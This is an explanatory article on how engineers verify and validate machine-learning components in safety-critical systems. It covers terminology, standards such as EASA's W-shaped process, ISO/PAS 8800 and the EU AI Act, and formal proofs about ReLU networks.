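# Testing frameworks for verifying and validating machine-learning algorithms in safety-relevant use

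## What verification, validation and a validated test method mean

Verification and validation are checks that engineers make on a system before people depend on it. Verification checks whether the system meets the requirements it was built to. Validation checks whether it does what its users need under the conditions in which they will use it. A system can pass either check and fail the other. Both terms come from quality management and systems engineering.

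Some safety-relevant systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical function to data instead of from rules written by a programmer. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, lists medical imaging, self-driving vehicles, avionics and mobile robots among the areas where engineers now apply deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). Some of these industries, such as commercial aviation, have strong safety records to protect. The report cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights, so someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

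The National Academies define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. They consider a system safe, though not free of risk, once its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. In many industries, the developer has to show this in a safety case or assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence may be a proof, a test result, a simulation or a record of accidents, and the strength of the argument depends on the methods that produced this evidence.

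### The definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the basic terms in its *Outline* (2025), a sketch of a future international standard on AI testing. The *Outline* credits its wording for verification and validation to ISO 9000, the quality-management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Verification activities ensure that "the design and development outputs meet the input requirements", meaning the system's specifications, which are written statements of required behaviour precise enough to check. Validation is meant to ensure that those outputs meet the needs of the "specified application or intended use".

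NIST also notes that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the needs of the organisation that will own the system. A supplier can verify its product using only the specification, but must know who will use the product and for what in order to validate it.

Suppose a supplier sells software that detects pedestrians in images from a camera behind a car's windscreen, and the car brakes automatically when a person is in its path. The supplier and the carmaker have agreed that the detector must find 99% of labelled pedestrians taller than 80 pixels in the test set. An engineer can verify that the detector meets this requirement. Validation is needed to establish whether the system meets the carmaker's actual need, which is to prevent collisions on the roads where the carmaker sells the car.

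NIST's table of concepts contains two more terms, evaluation and testing, which people often use as if they meant the same.

| Term | How NIST understands it | In the case of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The general term: finding out, in numbers or in words, whether or how far something meets documented criteria, by a documented method | Any organised attempt to judge the detector, including interviews with drivers |
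| Verification | An evaluation whose goal is to compare the system with its specification | Checking the 99% requirement |
| Validation | An evaluation whose goal is to compare the system with its intended use | Checking whether cars with the system hit fewer people |
| Testing | One method of evaluation among many: a strictly specified, repeatable procedure that measures one or more characteristics | Running the detector on a fixed set of images and counting the people it finds |

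Testing is thus a way to gather evidence, while verification and validation are purposes for gathering it. If a carmaker reports only that it "tested" its detector, it hasn't specified which purpose the test served.

The vocabulary has not settled. NIST puts "evaluation" at the top of its hierarchy, but a draft technical specification from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2025) uses the word much more narrowly, for one of three components of "verification and validation analysis", alongside mathematical methods and simulation. The draft went back to its committee in October 2025, and a second version (ISO/IEC, 2026) reached the approval stage in February 2026. NIST still had only an outline of its testing standard at the end of July 2026. In August it published a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), in which it again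 asked readers how it should define testing, evaluation, validation and verification. ISO (2026) has also issued a fifth edition of ISO 9000 itself, ten months after NIST wrote its outline.

### The "validation set"

Machine-learning practice can cause confusion because it also uses the word "validation" for a step in developing a model. A team that trains a detector usually divides its images into three parts. It fits the model to the training set. It then uses a second part, called the validation set, to compare candidate models or settings, such as the confidence score above which the detector reports a person. It leaves the third part, the test set, untouched until the end. Images that the team keeps out of training to estimate performance are called held-out data.

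A validation set in machine learning is unrelated to intended use. It usually comes from the same cameras, streets and annotators as the training images, and because the team keeps the settings that score best on it, the score tends to overstate the model's performance. When a machine-learning engineer reports "99% validation accuracy", a safety engineer may wrongly conclude that the detector has been validated. In the ISO sense, even the score on the untouched test set is evidence for verification rather than validation, because it shows whether the detector meets a numerical requirement.

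NIST discusses a related ambiguity in the phrases "test data" and "test time", which in machine learning often just refer to running a model on inputs from outside the training set. It considers the double use harmless as long as readers can tell the two meanings apart. "Validation" is riskier because both of its senses can appear in the same safety file, each with a percentage.

### How the detector can meet its specification and still fail

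To verify the 99% requirement, an engineer runs the detector on the test set and counts how many labelled pedestrians it finds. Human annotators label pedestrians by drawing boxes around them. The detector also draws boxes, and a pedestrian counts as found when the detector's box and the annotator's box overlap by some minimum share of the total area they cover. The annotators' boxes and this matching rule form the test oracle, software testers' term for whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong.

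Suppose the detector scores 99.2%. The 80-pixel limit is the easiest part of the requirement to overlook, and it may be the most dangerous. In a simple camera model, a person of height *H* at distance *Z* appears *h* = *fH*/*Z* pixels tall, where *f* is the focal length of the camera in pixels. With *f* = 1,200, a 1.7-metre adult appears 80 pixels tall at 25.5 metres, and a 1.1-metre child does at 16.5 metres. A car at 50 km/h that begins to brake after 0.3 seconds and slows by 8 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. At that distance the child is 81 pixels tall, just inside the requirement. On a wet road, the car may slow by only 5 metres per second squared and need about 23 metres, where the child is about 57 pixels tall. The detector could miss every such child at that distance without lowering its score, because the requirement excludes people who appear less than 80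 pixels tall.

An average also doesn't show which pedestrians the detector misses. If the test set contains 10,000 labelled pedestrians, a 99% requirement allows 100 misses. If 80 of those pedestrians use wheelchairs, the detector can miss all 80, plus 20 other people, and still meet the requirement.

The requirement also sets no limit on false alarms, so a detector that drew boxes over every part of every image would find all the pedestrians and pass, but the car would keep braking when nobody was in the way. It also counts only people whom annotators labelled. If they skipped anyone half hidden behind a parked van, the test would not count the detector's failures to find the people most likely to step out unseen.

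The carmaker has an operational design domain for the system, meaning the types of road, speeds, light and weather in which it intends the system to work. The test images may come from summer days in one city, while customers drive through snow and December dusk. Such a difference between the test data and the data a system meets in use is called distribution shift. The National Academies make the same point about safety cases in general, whose success depends on operating conditions being similar to those the designers considered.

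Even a perfect detector cannot stop a car by itself. The software also has to follow a person from image to image, estimate the distance and decide to brake, the brakes have to respond, and the driver may steer or accelerate in the meantime. NIST makes a similar point about security, that an organisation which checks only the model and not the infrastructure around it has not measured the security of the system. Conversely, a detector that finds only 97% of labelled pedestrians fails verification, but a car that combines it with a good radar might prevent more collisions than the people who wrote the specification had hoped.

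### Why a better specification is only part of the answer

The carmaker can close gaps in the requirement by adding a limit on false alarms, lowering the pixel threshold to match wet-road braking, and demanding 99% separately for children and wheelchair users. With conventional software, engineers can close many gaps this way because they can trace a requirement through the whole of development.

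Engineers usually organise that work by the V-model, which the National Academies describe as the historical standard for rigorous system development. It leads from requirements through specification and design to testing, acceptance by the customer and maintenance. It is meant to expose errors early, because an error found late costs far more to fix than one found during requirements analysis. Engineers can trace a requirement such as "release the brakes when the driver presses the accelerator" to a part of the design, then to specific lines of code, and then to the tests that exercise those lines. A learned component breaks several of these links.

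Part of the specification is implicit in the training data. No document defines what a pedestrian looks like. Most detectors are built with supervised learning, in which each training image has a label such as "pedestrian" and the training algorithm fits a function that maps the images to their labels. Whether a man pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian may therefore depend on how a few hundred annotators happened to label such images. A safety engineer could in principle review the data instead, but NIST notes that the training set may be wholly or partly unavailable, or too large to review, and that training samples can interact in ways that are hard to reason about.

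No line of code corresponds to a requirement either. The program that runs the detector multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and almost the same program could sort photographs of tumours. The detector's response to children depends on millions of fitted values. Processing a single image runs practically every line of code, so programmers' usual measure of thoroughness, the share of the code that the tests have run, is useless here. Engineers normally check a complicated product by splitting it into units, testing each unit and then testing the connections between them. NIST warns that these methods are often difficult to apply to AI systems without adaptation, and that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a specification, is not generally achievable for large models.

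A programmer can fix ordinary software by editing one function and repeating the tests that touch it, but retraining a detector may change every fitted value. If the detector mishandles snow and the team retrains it with 5,000 additional winter images, it gets better in snow but may get worse at detecting children at dusk. ISO/IEC note that software updates, improved algorithms and new data can affect the conditions under which people carry out or repeat verification and validation. A test result therefore applies only to one version of the detector, and NIST treats such results as time-bound even when the version stays the same, because the surroundings change.

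The hardest problem is defining correct behaviour. A camera image may show a reflection in a shop window, a life-size figure on a bus shelter, a passenger behind the glass of a tram, or a woman at the kerb who might step out. People can disagree about each of these, but an annotator has to decide whether to draw a box. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the functions of some AI systems are difficult to describe formally. They also give an example in which the right answer changes over time. Developers have tested self-driving technology among human-driven cars, and as more cars drive themselves, it becomes difficult to know beforehand what result a test should give.

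These difficulties also fall on different people. In the usual supply chain NIST describes, a model's developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the technical insight. In the example, the supplier knows which images went into training and the carmaker knows where its customers drive, so neither can validate the detector without the other.

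When engineers cannot reason from the requirement to the code, they have to rely more on observing what the system does. Their trust in the detector then depends on whether the tests are trustworthy.

### What laboratories mean by a validated method

Before anyone can rely on a laboratory's measurement of lead in drinking water, someone has to show that its method measures lead, and how well. "Validated" here describes the method, not the water. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate any method that it has developed itself or uses outside the method's intended scope. The idea of intended use thus applies to procedures as well as products, and it also applies to instruments. Under definitions published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, measuring equipment is confirmed only after someone has demonstrated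 and documented that it is fit for its intended use, in respects such as range and resolution.

ISO 5725, a standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, divides accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is the closeness between the average of many results and an accepted reference value. Precision is the closeness of the results to one another, regardless of the true value. Suppose a reference sample contains 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre and a method returns 12.1, 12.0, 12.1 and 11.9. The method is precise, but its results are about 2 micrograms per litre too high. Without the reference sample, this error would go unnoticed because the four results agree so closely.

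Precision depends on what stays fixed between measurements. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same laboratory repeats the test under the same conditions. Reproducibility, which is normally worse, is how closely results agree when different laboratories apply the same method to the same material with their own staff and equipment.

A method also has a detection limit, the smallest amount it can reliably distinguish from none. A laboratory that reports "no lead found" has established only that any lead present is below that limit. The method's range of use covers the concentrations and sample types for which the laboratory has shown it to work, for instance between 1 and 50 micrograms per litre in drinking water. The same procedure may fail in seawater, where salt interferes with the reading.

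For the pedestrian detector, the test set with its labels and matching rule is the instrument, the detector is the sample and 99.2% is the reading. But while a chemist can buy a sample with a certified lead content, nobody sells a detector with a certified rate of prevented collisions. The nearest substitute is a detector with a known fault. An engineer can train one version without any images of children, run the test and check whether the fault lowers the score, which it might not do with the 80-pixel requirement.

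Laboratory practice yields four questions, which apply equally to a proof, a simulation, a benchmark or a record of accidents.

1. Does the method measure the property that people claim for it? Social scientists call the degree to which it does so construct validity. The score of 99.2% measures agreement with annotators about large figures in one collection of images, and a carmaker that presents it as a measure of collision avoidance has changed the property. NIST starts its own plans for AI measurement at the same place: first specify the property, then describe the metric and the measurement method together with their characteristics.

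2. Does it catch known faults, at a known rate? This is the counterpart of the detection limit. If a fault affects one pedestrian in 10,000, a random test set of 1,000 pedestrians has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%, of containing even one person whom it affects. A clean result from that test says little about faults so rare. The rate of false alarms matters too, since a test that condemns sound detectors will soon lose its users.

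3. Does it come with a stated uncertainty and a stated range of use? A score of 99.2% from 1,000 pedestrians is much weaker evidence than the same score from 100,000, and either holds only for conditions like those in the images. NIST wants evaluators to document how accurate, how general and how uncertain their results are, what they could not measure, and how far the results will remain applicable as time passes and the environment changes.

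4. Do other organisations get the same result? Repeatability comes cheaply in software, where the same detector on the same images will usually return the same score every time. The informative experiment is for a second organisation to follow the written method with its own cameras, streets and annotators. If it arrives at 94%, much of the original figure belonged to the first organisation's images.

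The same design choice can make a method do well on one of these questions and badly on another. NIST observes that a narrower, less rich concept can make an evaluation more reliable while compromising its validity. The 80-pixel requirement, for example, excludes the distant, half-hidden and ambiguous people over whom two laboratories sharing the same images would have disagreed. The laboratories will therefore get exactly the same score, but the test leaves out some of the people whom the car has to avoid.

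## What standards and regulators require

A standard records what a committee of experts could agree on. National standards bodies send members to the technical committees of ISO and IEC, and other committees write standards for aviation, railways and space. NIST describes the process as a rigorous and sometimes lengthy search for consensus. The experts' agreement doesn't establish how many faults a test finds, though they may know from long experience that the test is worth running. It therefore matters what evidence each document requires from a developer and whether it sets a numerical threshold for accepting that evidence.

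### What conventional standards assume

Much of today's safety-related software follows three standards designed for hand-written code. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, and aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a basis for approving airborne software. All three require more work where a failure would do more harm.

IEC 61508 sets numerical targets. At its highest safety integrity level, a safety function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Engineers can calculate such a rate for hardware from data on how its parts fail. A programming mistake, by contrast, causes the same failure every time the same conditions arise, and only a change to the design removes it. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure. For systematic failures, the three standards mostly prescribe a disciplined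 process instead of a failure rate.

That process relies on traceability from requirements to code and tests, and on structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires a strict form called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program brakes if a person is ahead and the car is moving and the driver is not accelerating. Three conditions give eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. All three conditions are true in one test, and exactly one is false in each of the others. If the programmer typed "or" instead of the second "and", the test with nobody ahead would reveal the mistake because the car would brake.

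Neither tool carries over to a learned component, for the reasons given in the previous section. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It lists largely the same obstacles to verification and validation as the previous section, and adds that the behaviour of AI systems is hard to predict.

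Some researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes standards for European space projects, describes a measure of the share of a network's artificial neurons that a test set activates. Under one definition, coverage is full if every hidden neuron gives a positive output for at least one test input. The analogy with code is loose because nobody assigned a purpose to individual neurons, so ECSS calls the measure a proxy for the effectiveness of a test set.

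### The W-shaped process in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed one of the most detailed alternatives. It grew out of a 2020 project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learning software for aircraft, in which EASA adapted the V-model to machine learning. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* explains that the new version adds a procedure for managing data and training, with its own verification steps. The V becomes a W because developers go down and up twice. They prepare data, train a model and verify it, then implement the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

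EASA published the process in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper in March 2024. The paper is guidance, not law, and covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. It separates objectives, which an applicant should achieve, from "anticipated means of compliance", which are suggested ways to achieve them. A camera system that finds the runway during landing can serve as an example.

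**Requirements.** The applicant derives requirements for the learned component from what the aircraft needs. These include the component's operational design domain, which may be narrower than the whole aircraft system's. For example, the runway detector might work only in visibility above 2 kilometres, although the aircraft can land in less. The applicant then needs requirements for detecting when the camera has left the component's domain. Experts review whether the domain's parameters and their ranges are correct and complete.

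Training tends to produce requirements that nobody could have worked out from the aircraft's needs, such as a certain brightness range for images. EASA asks the applicant to validate these derived requirements and pass them to the people responsible for the system's safety assessment. This restores some of the traceability lost in training, but it doesn't link a requirement to particular learned parameter values.

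For data management, the applicant writes requirements for the data before collecting it, covering accuracy, resolution, origin, labelling, completeness and representativeness. The applicant must be able to trace every data set to its source and reproduce each operation on it.

EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. If the runway detector's domain has six parameters, such as distance, height, sideways offset, time of day, visibility and runway width, and the applicant divides each into ten ranges, there are 10^6 boxes. Twenty images per box would mean 20 million images, and a seventh parameter divided the same way would multiply that by ten. The applicant may exclude boxes that describe situations that cannot occur on an approach, but someone has to identify them. Filling every remaining box does not guarantee completeness,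 since all 20 images in a box might come from the same airfield. EASA's research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, concluded that applicants must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually extensive expert judgement.

Data are representative if they follow the distribution that the system will meet. For a single parameter such as altitude, a standard statistical test can compare the two distributions. Images are harder because, as EASA points out, nobody can codify every possible background. EASA describes a more general check, a function *D* that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. The applicant has to show that *D* gives a high probability for data sets known to come from that distribution and a low one for data sets known not to. EASA also tells applicants to set requirements for a technique before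 choosing it, so that they don't justify it after seeing the result.

**Separation of the data.** The applicant splits the data into training, validation and test sets. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the other two, while for less critical uses EASA would consider some overlap. Having no shared data points ensures only weak independence, because two consecutive frames of a landing video are different data points but nearly the same picture. A detector trained on one frame is likely to do well on the other. ECSS warns about this kind of data leakage, in which information about the test set reaches the model during training, and advises developers to look for it in data with a time sequence or a hierarchy. In the runway example, the applicant could keep whole airports out of training.

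**Training and verification of the learning process.** The applicant describes the model's architecture and how it will train the model, and uses the validation set to compare candidates. Only after this comparison, the applicant uses the test set to check performance against the requirements. It also checks stability and robustness, meaning whether small or adverse changes to an image produce large changes in the output. It must also support a claim about generalisation, the model's performance on unseen data. The process addresses the completeness and representativeness of the data first because any bound on that performance depends on them.

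**Verification of the model as implemented.** The model that passed these tests usually ran on large processors in a laboratory. Engineers may round its fitted values so that it fits on an aircraft's computer. If the values lie between −1 and 1 and the computer stores each in 8 bits, the values it can store are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can shift each one by up to 0.004. A single shift is harmless, but a detector contains millions of them, and together they may lower a runway's score from 0.51 to 0.49, below a detection threshold of 0.50. The applicant therefore runs the test set again on the implemented version, which EASA calls the inference model. ECSS lists software tools that search for inputs on which the original and rounded models disagree.

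Near the end of the process, independent reviewers check that the team managed the data properly and that the domain and data sets were appropriate. This check comes late because failures of the implemented model can reveal gaps in the data that nobody noticed during collection. The process then returns to the ordinary V-model, with verification of the complete component and the system around it.

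The W covers every kind of evidence, but it doesn't set how well the runway detector must perform. EASA asks for an "appropriate level of performance", and the number has to come from the aircraft's safety assessment. It is also unclear whether applicants can meet every objective. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, 2025) reports criticism that some objectives can only be verified empirically and others can't be verified at all. According to a research report published by EASA, several areas need more research before efficient and practicable means of compliance are available.

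In a second aviation effort, a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, has been writing a standard that will be published as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Christensen described it in 2025 as still in development.

### What the other documents ask for

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), numbered TS 42119-2, extends an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers list what could go wrong, rank each risk by likelihood and consequence, and choose tests accordingly. The document adds two levels of testing, one for data quality and one for the model, between testing individual units of code and testing how they work together. If testers are concerned that a pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users, they might check how many wheelchair users appear in the data and then measure the model's performance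 on them separately. They repeat the initial model tests periodically once the system is in use.

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the correct answers in a data set. The document also defines the term, as the values in the labels, and warns that these may not match the real world. A developer can therefore follow the procedure faithfully and still test against incorrect labels.

Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is the draft on verification and validation analysis mentioned in the previous section. The US standards institute ANSI lists the 2026 version as a final draft. The draft covers simulation, among other subjects, but regulators have separate rules for judging whether a simulator is credible.

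TR 5469 helps engineers decide how much evidence they need. Its example scheme assigns an AI function a usage level based on its role. Level A1 applies when AI can make automated decisions inside a safety-relevant system, as in automatic braking. Level C applies when AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often an emergency shutdown has to act. Level D applies when engineers have separated the AI so well that it cannot affect safety. The scheme combines the usage level with a class that reflects how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. A developer may therefore reduce the evidence required by moving the learned component to a less critical role instead of testing it more.

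In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by inadequate performance rather than faults. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive the AI's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage data through its own life cycle, verify and validate the result, and monitor it in use. They also have to write an assurance argument, for which AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is one possible template.

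The ECSS handbook gives the most concrete list of tests. In slice testing, engineers choose an important group of inputs, such as high-risk obstacles or images in poor light, and set a performance threshold for that group. This would expose a detector that meets a 99% average but misses every wheelchair user. ECSS also recommends tests with inputs from outside the training distribution, with sensor noise that allows for ageing equipment, and with deliberately misleading inputs. It says engineers must verify and validate the scripts that automate these tests. The handbook does not cover Category A software, whose failure could be catastrophic.

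The railway sector remains the most cautious. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European software standard EN 50716, adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. It names four challenges that CENELEC is not yet confident can be solved, even with techniques now in development: ensuring that the training data are complete and accurate, verifying the trained software, validating that it "has learned the correct function", and coping with adversarial attacks and missing causality. Comments closed on 26 June 2026, and publication is expected in April 2027.

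| Document | Scope | Evidence demanded | Numerical pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, for comparison | Conventional airborne software | Tests traced to requirements; structural coverage | Full coverage of the kind set for the software's level; no failure rate |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning in aviation that assists or works with people | Data checks, verification of trained and implemented models, independent checks | None; the applicant derives targets from the safety assessment |
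| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Testing of any AI system | Documented tests chosen by risk, including tests of data and model | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 (draft) | Verification and validation analysis of any AI system | Formal methods, simulation, evaluation | None in its stated scope |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in or around safety functions | Properties and acceptance criteria chosen for each application | None; guidance on deriving criteria |
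| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements, data records, tests, assurance argument | None that applies to all; the developer derives targets |
| ECSS handbook | Space software, except Category A | Data checks and model tests suited to the application | None; each project sets its own |
| CENELEC draft amendment | Railway software | Existing duties; guidance on AI and AI-based tools | None added |

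Leaving out thresholds is partly justified, because a 1% miss rate could be tolerable in a system that sorts satellite images and unacceptable in one that lands aircraft. But without thresholds, two developers can comply with the same document and have very different failure rates.

### When the European law applies

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turns some of these expectations into legal duties. It requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the intended purpose, but it leaves providers to choose the values.

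Harmonised standards are meant to supply the details. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, regulators presume that a product made according to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties, partly because the European committees had not finished the standards for the AI Act. The resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

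For aviation, the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation instead of applying its high-risk duties directly. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

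### Proposals for language models and agents

Most of these documents are written for components with a narrow task, such as finding runways. A language model accepts any text. An agent, which carries out a task through a series of its own actions, also changes the situation it has to respond to next. Counting test images in each range of parameter values would help little with these systems, because nobody has a short list of parameters that describes every possible request.

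EASA is widening its guidance in stages. Its Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also explores Level 3 systems, which may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Language models are at an earlier stage. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed them among the emerging technologies it would discuss with industry that month.

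The same paper contains a rule that already fits many uses of language models. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, the formal demonstration that engineers can rely on it. If they rely on the output without that check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. For example, an airline might not need to qualify a language model that searches maintenance records if a mechanic checked every record, including those the model had not selected. If the mechanic read only the selected records, the airline would be relying on the model not to miss one that reported a crack, so it should qualify the model.

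CENELEC's draft likewise deals with language models mainly as tools for writing code, test cases and documentation. Many of these models run on a supplier's servers and change without the user doing anything, so the draft advises railway companies to record the versions of models and data and to consider keeping local copies. Without such records or copies, a company might be unable to reproduce a test it relied on five years earlier.

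ISO and IEC plan two specialised parts of the 42119 series. One covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and the other covers systems that generate text in response to prompts. NIST's draft framework for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), called TEVV-Athlon, is more general and covers language models and agents as well as older kinds of machine learning.

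The framework has four stages. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, an organisation first sets out its objectives and organises the evaluation around them, then defines what to measure and builds the assessment. In the later stages, it takes the measurements and judges what the evidence means. The assessment consists of what NIST calls Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks. Each Block relates to a concept the organisation wants to measure.

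Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters. The hospital's objective might be that patients go home with correct instructions about their drugs, and it might choose dose accuracy as a concept to measure. For an Event, the model could draft letters for 500 past patients, with a script as the Tool that compares each dose with the prescription record. The hospital would still have to notice that the script could miss a drug left out of a letter, because there would be no dose to compare. The framework gives the hospital an occasion to think about this problem, but no method that is sure to catch it.

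### Flexible frameworks or prescribed methods

NIST chose this flexibility deliberately. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with "one-size-fits-all tests", and NIST says that its planned testing standard will not focus on specific methods either. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, supported this approach in *HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), arguing that the field is changing fast. It also wanted NIST to cover more kinds of evaluation, including benchmarks, which give figures for comparing models.

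There is a good case for flexible testing requirements. A committee that takes three years to prescribe a test for language models may finish after developers have moved on to agents. A fixed test also encourages people to focus on passing it. In Corporate Compliance Insights, a compliance practitioner warned that once an assessment becomes standard, its questions turn into checkboxes, and an organisation can become very good at showing that it completed the assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk.

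Flexible frameworks make systems harder to compare. Suppose one supplier reports that its detector finds 99% of pedestrians on summer streets, and another reports 96% on winter roads at night. Both may have followed the same framework, but a carmaker cannot tell from these figures which detector is better. If a standard prescribed the images, labels and matching rule, the carmaker could compare the two, and a second laboratory could repeat the test. NIST's AI 800-2 guidance on benchmark tests of language models addresses part of the need for comparable, repeatable tests, and laboratory accreditation addresses another part.

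Compliance can still become a box-ticking exercise under a flexible framework, because an organisation that chooses its own objectives can choose easy ones, and a supplier under pressure to sell has a reason to. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for, whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and which evidence needs independent assessment. These questions help only if the authority has the expertise and access to challenge the answers.

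The disagreement is largely about whether any test method for learned systems is good enough to prescribe. If a committee prescribes a method that misses half of all serious faults, developers will get comparable results but miss the same kinds of faults. A standard could instead let developers choose the method but require them to report how often it found faults they had planted, how uncertain its results are, and under which conditions those results hold. EASA's check on the function *D* already takes this approach to data sets by letting the applicant use any technique that can be shown to distinguish suitable from unsuitable data.

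## Mathematical proof about trained networks

The standards mainly call for tests, and a test shows only how a network responds to the inputs tried. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can rise or fall by one brightness level or stay the same, the image has 3^3072 versions, or about 10^1,466, which is too many to test them all.

Formal verification can cover a whole set of inputs at once. An engineer chooses a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of allowed outputs, and claims that the network's output *f*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. The engineer gives this claim to a solver, a program that proves the claim, finds a counterexample (an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*), or runs out of time. A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, because anyone can run the network on it.

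### Local robustness

For image classifiers, the property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. Suppose a network computes a score *f*ⱼ(*x*) for every class *j* and correctly assigns the image *x* to class *k*, which has the highest score. The network is robust around *x* with radius ε if

*f*ₖ(*x*′) > *f*ⱼ(*x*′) for every *j* ≠ *k* and every *x*′ such that |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for all *i*.

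In words, the network must assign the image to the same class as long as each number in the image changes by at most ε. Researchers usually write ε as a fraction of the brightness scale, so ε = 8/255 lets each number change by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. An adversarial example is an image *x*′ within this range that the network assigns to another class, although it may look the same as the original to a person.

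Testers can look for adversarial examples with an attack, a program that repeatedly adjusts the image in whichever direction most reduces the correct class's lead over the others. A successful attack shows that the network isn't robust around that image, but an attack that fails may have missed an adversarial example. Only a proof can rule that out.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

An example network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two hidden units, *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), and its output is *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is active when the number inside its brackets is positive. The claim is that *y* never exceeds 0.3.

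Bound propagation, the approach that needs the least computation, calculates the range of each quantity layer by layer. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The same holds for *h*₂. Adding the two upper limits gives *y* ≤ 0.4. This doesn't prove the claim, but it doesn't refute it either, because an upper bound may not be reachable. Here no input produces 0.4, because *h*₁ reaches 0.2 only if *x*₂ is 0.4, and *h*₂ reaches 0.2 only if *x*₂ is 0.6. Simple interval bounds don't account for both units depending on the same *x*₂.

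The solver can do better by considering separately which units are active. In each case the network reduces to a linear formula.

| Active units | Formula for *y* | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 0.2 |
| Only *h*₁ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.2 |
| Only *h*₂ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The output is at most 0.2 in every case, which proves the claim.

With *n* units there can be 2^*n* cases, too many to list for a realistic network. Branch-and-bound avoids most of them by splitting a case only when its bound is too loose. In the example, the solver might first split on *h*₁. If *h*₁ is inactive, then *y* = *h*₂ ≤ 0.2 and that branch is finished. If *h*₁ is active, the interval bound is still 0.4, so the solver splits again on *h*₂ and finishes both branches. This takes three cases instead of four. In a network with hundreds of units, whether a proof is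 possible depends on this saving.

A solver can also split the input ranges. If it splits the range of *x*₂ at 0.5, then *h*₁ ≤ 0.2 and *h*₂ ≤ 0.1 in the lower half, and the limits are swapped in the upper half. In both halves *y* ≤ 0.3, so a single split proves the claim. This works well for networks with a few inputs, but for an image with 3,072 input values, splitting each range just once would produce 2^3072 pieces.

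Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. When the number *z* inside a ReLU ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line *z*/2 + 0.1. Using this line for both units gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 0.1 + (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)/2 + 0.1 = *x*₁ − 0.3 ≤ 0.3.

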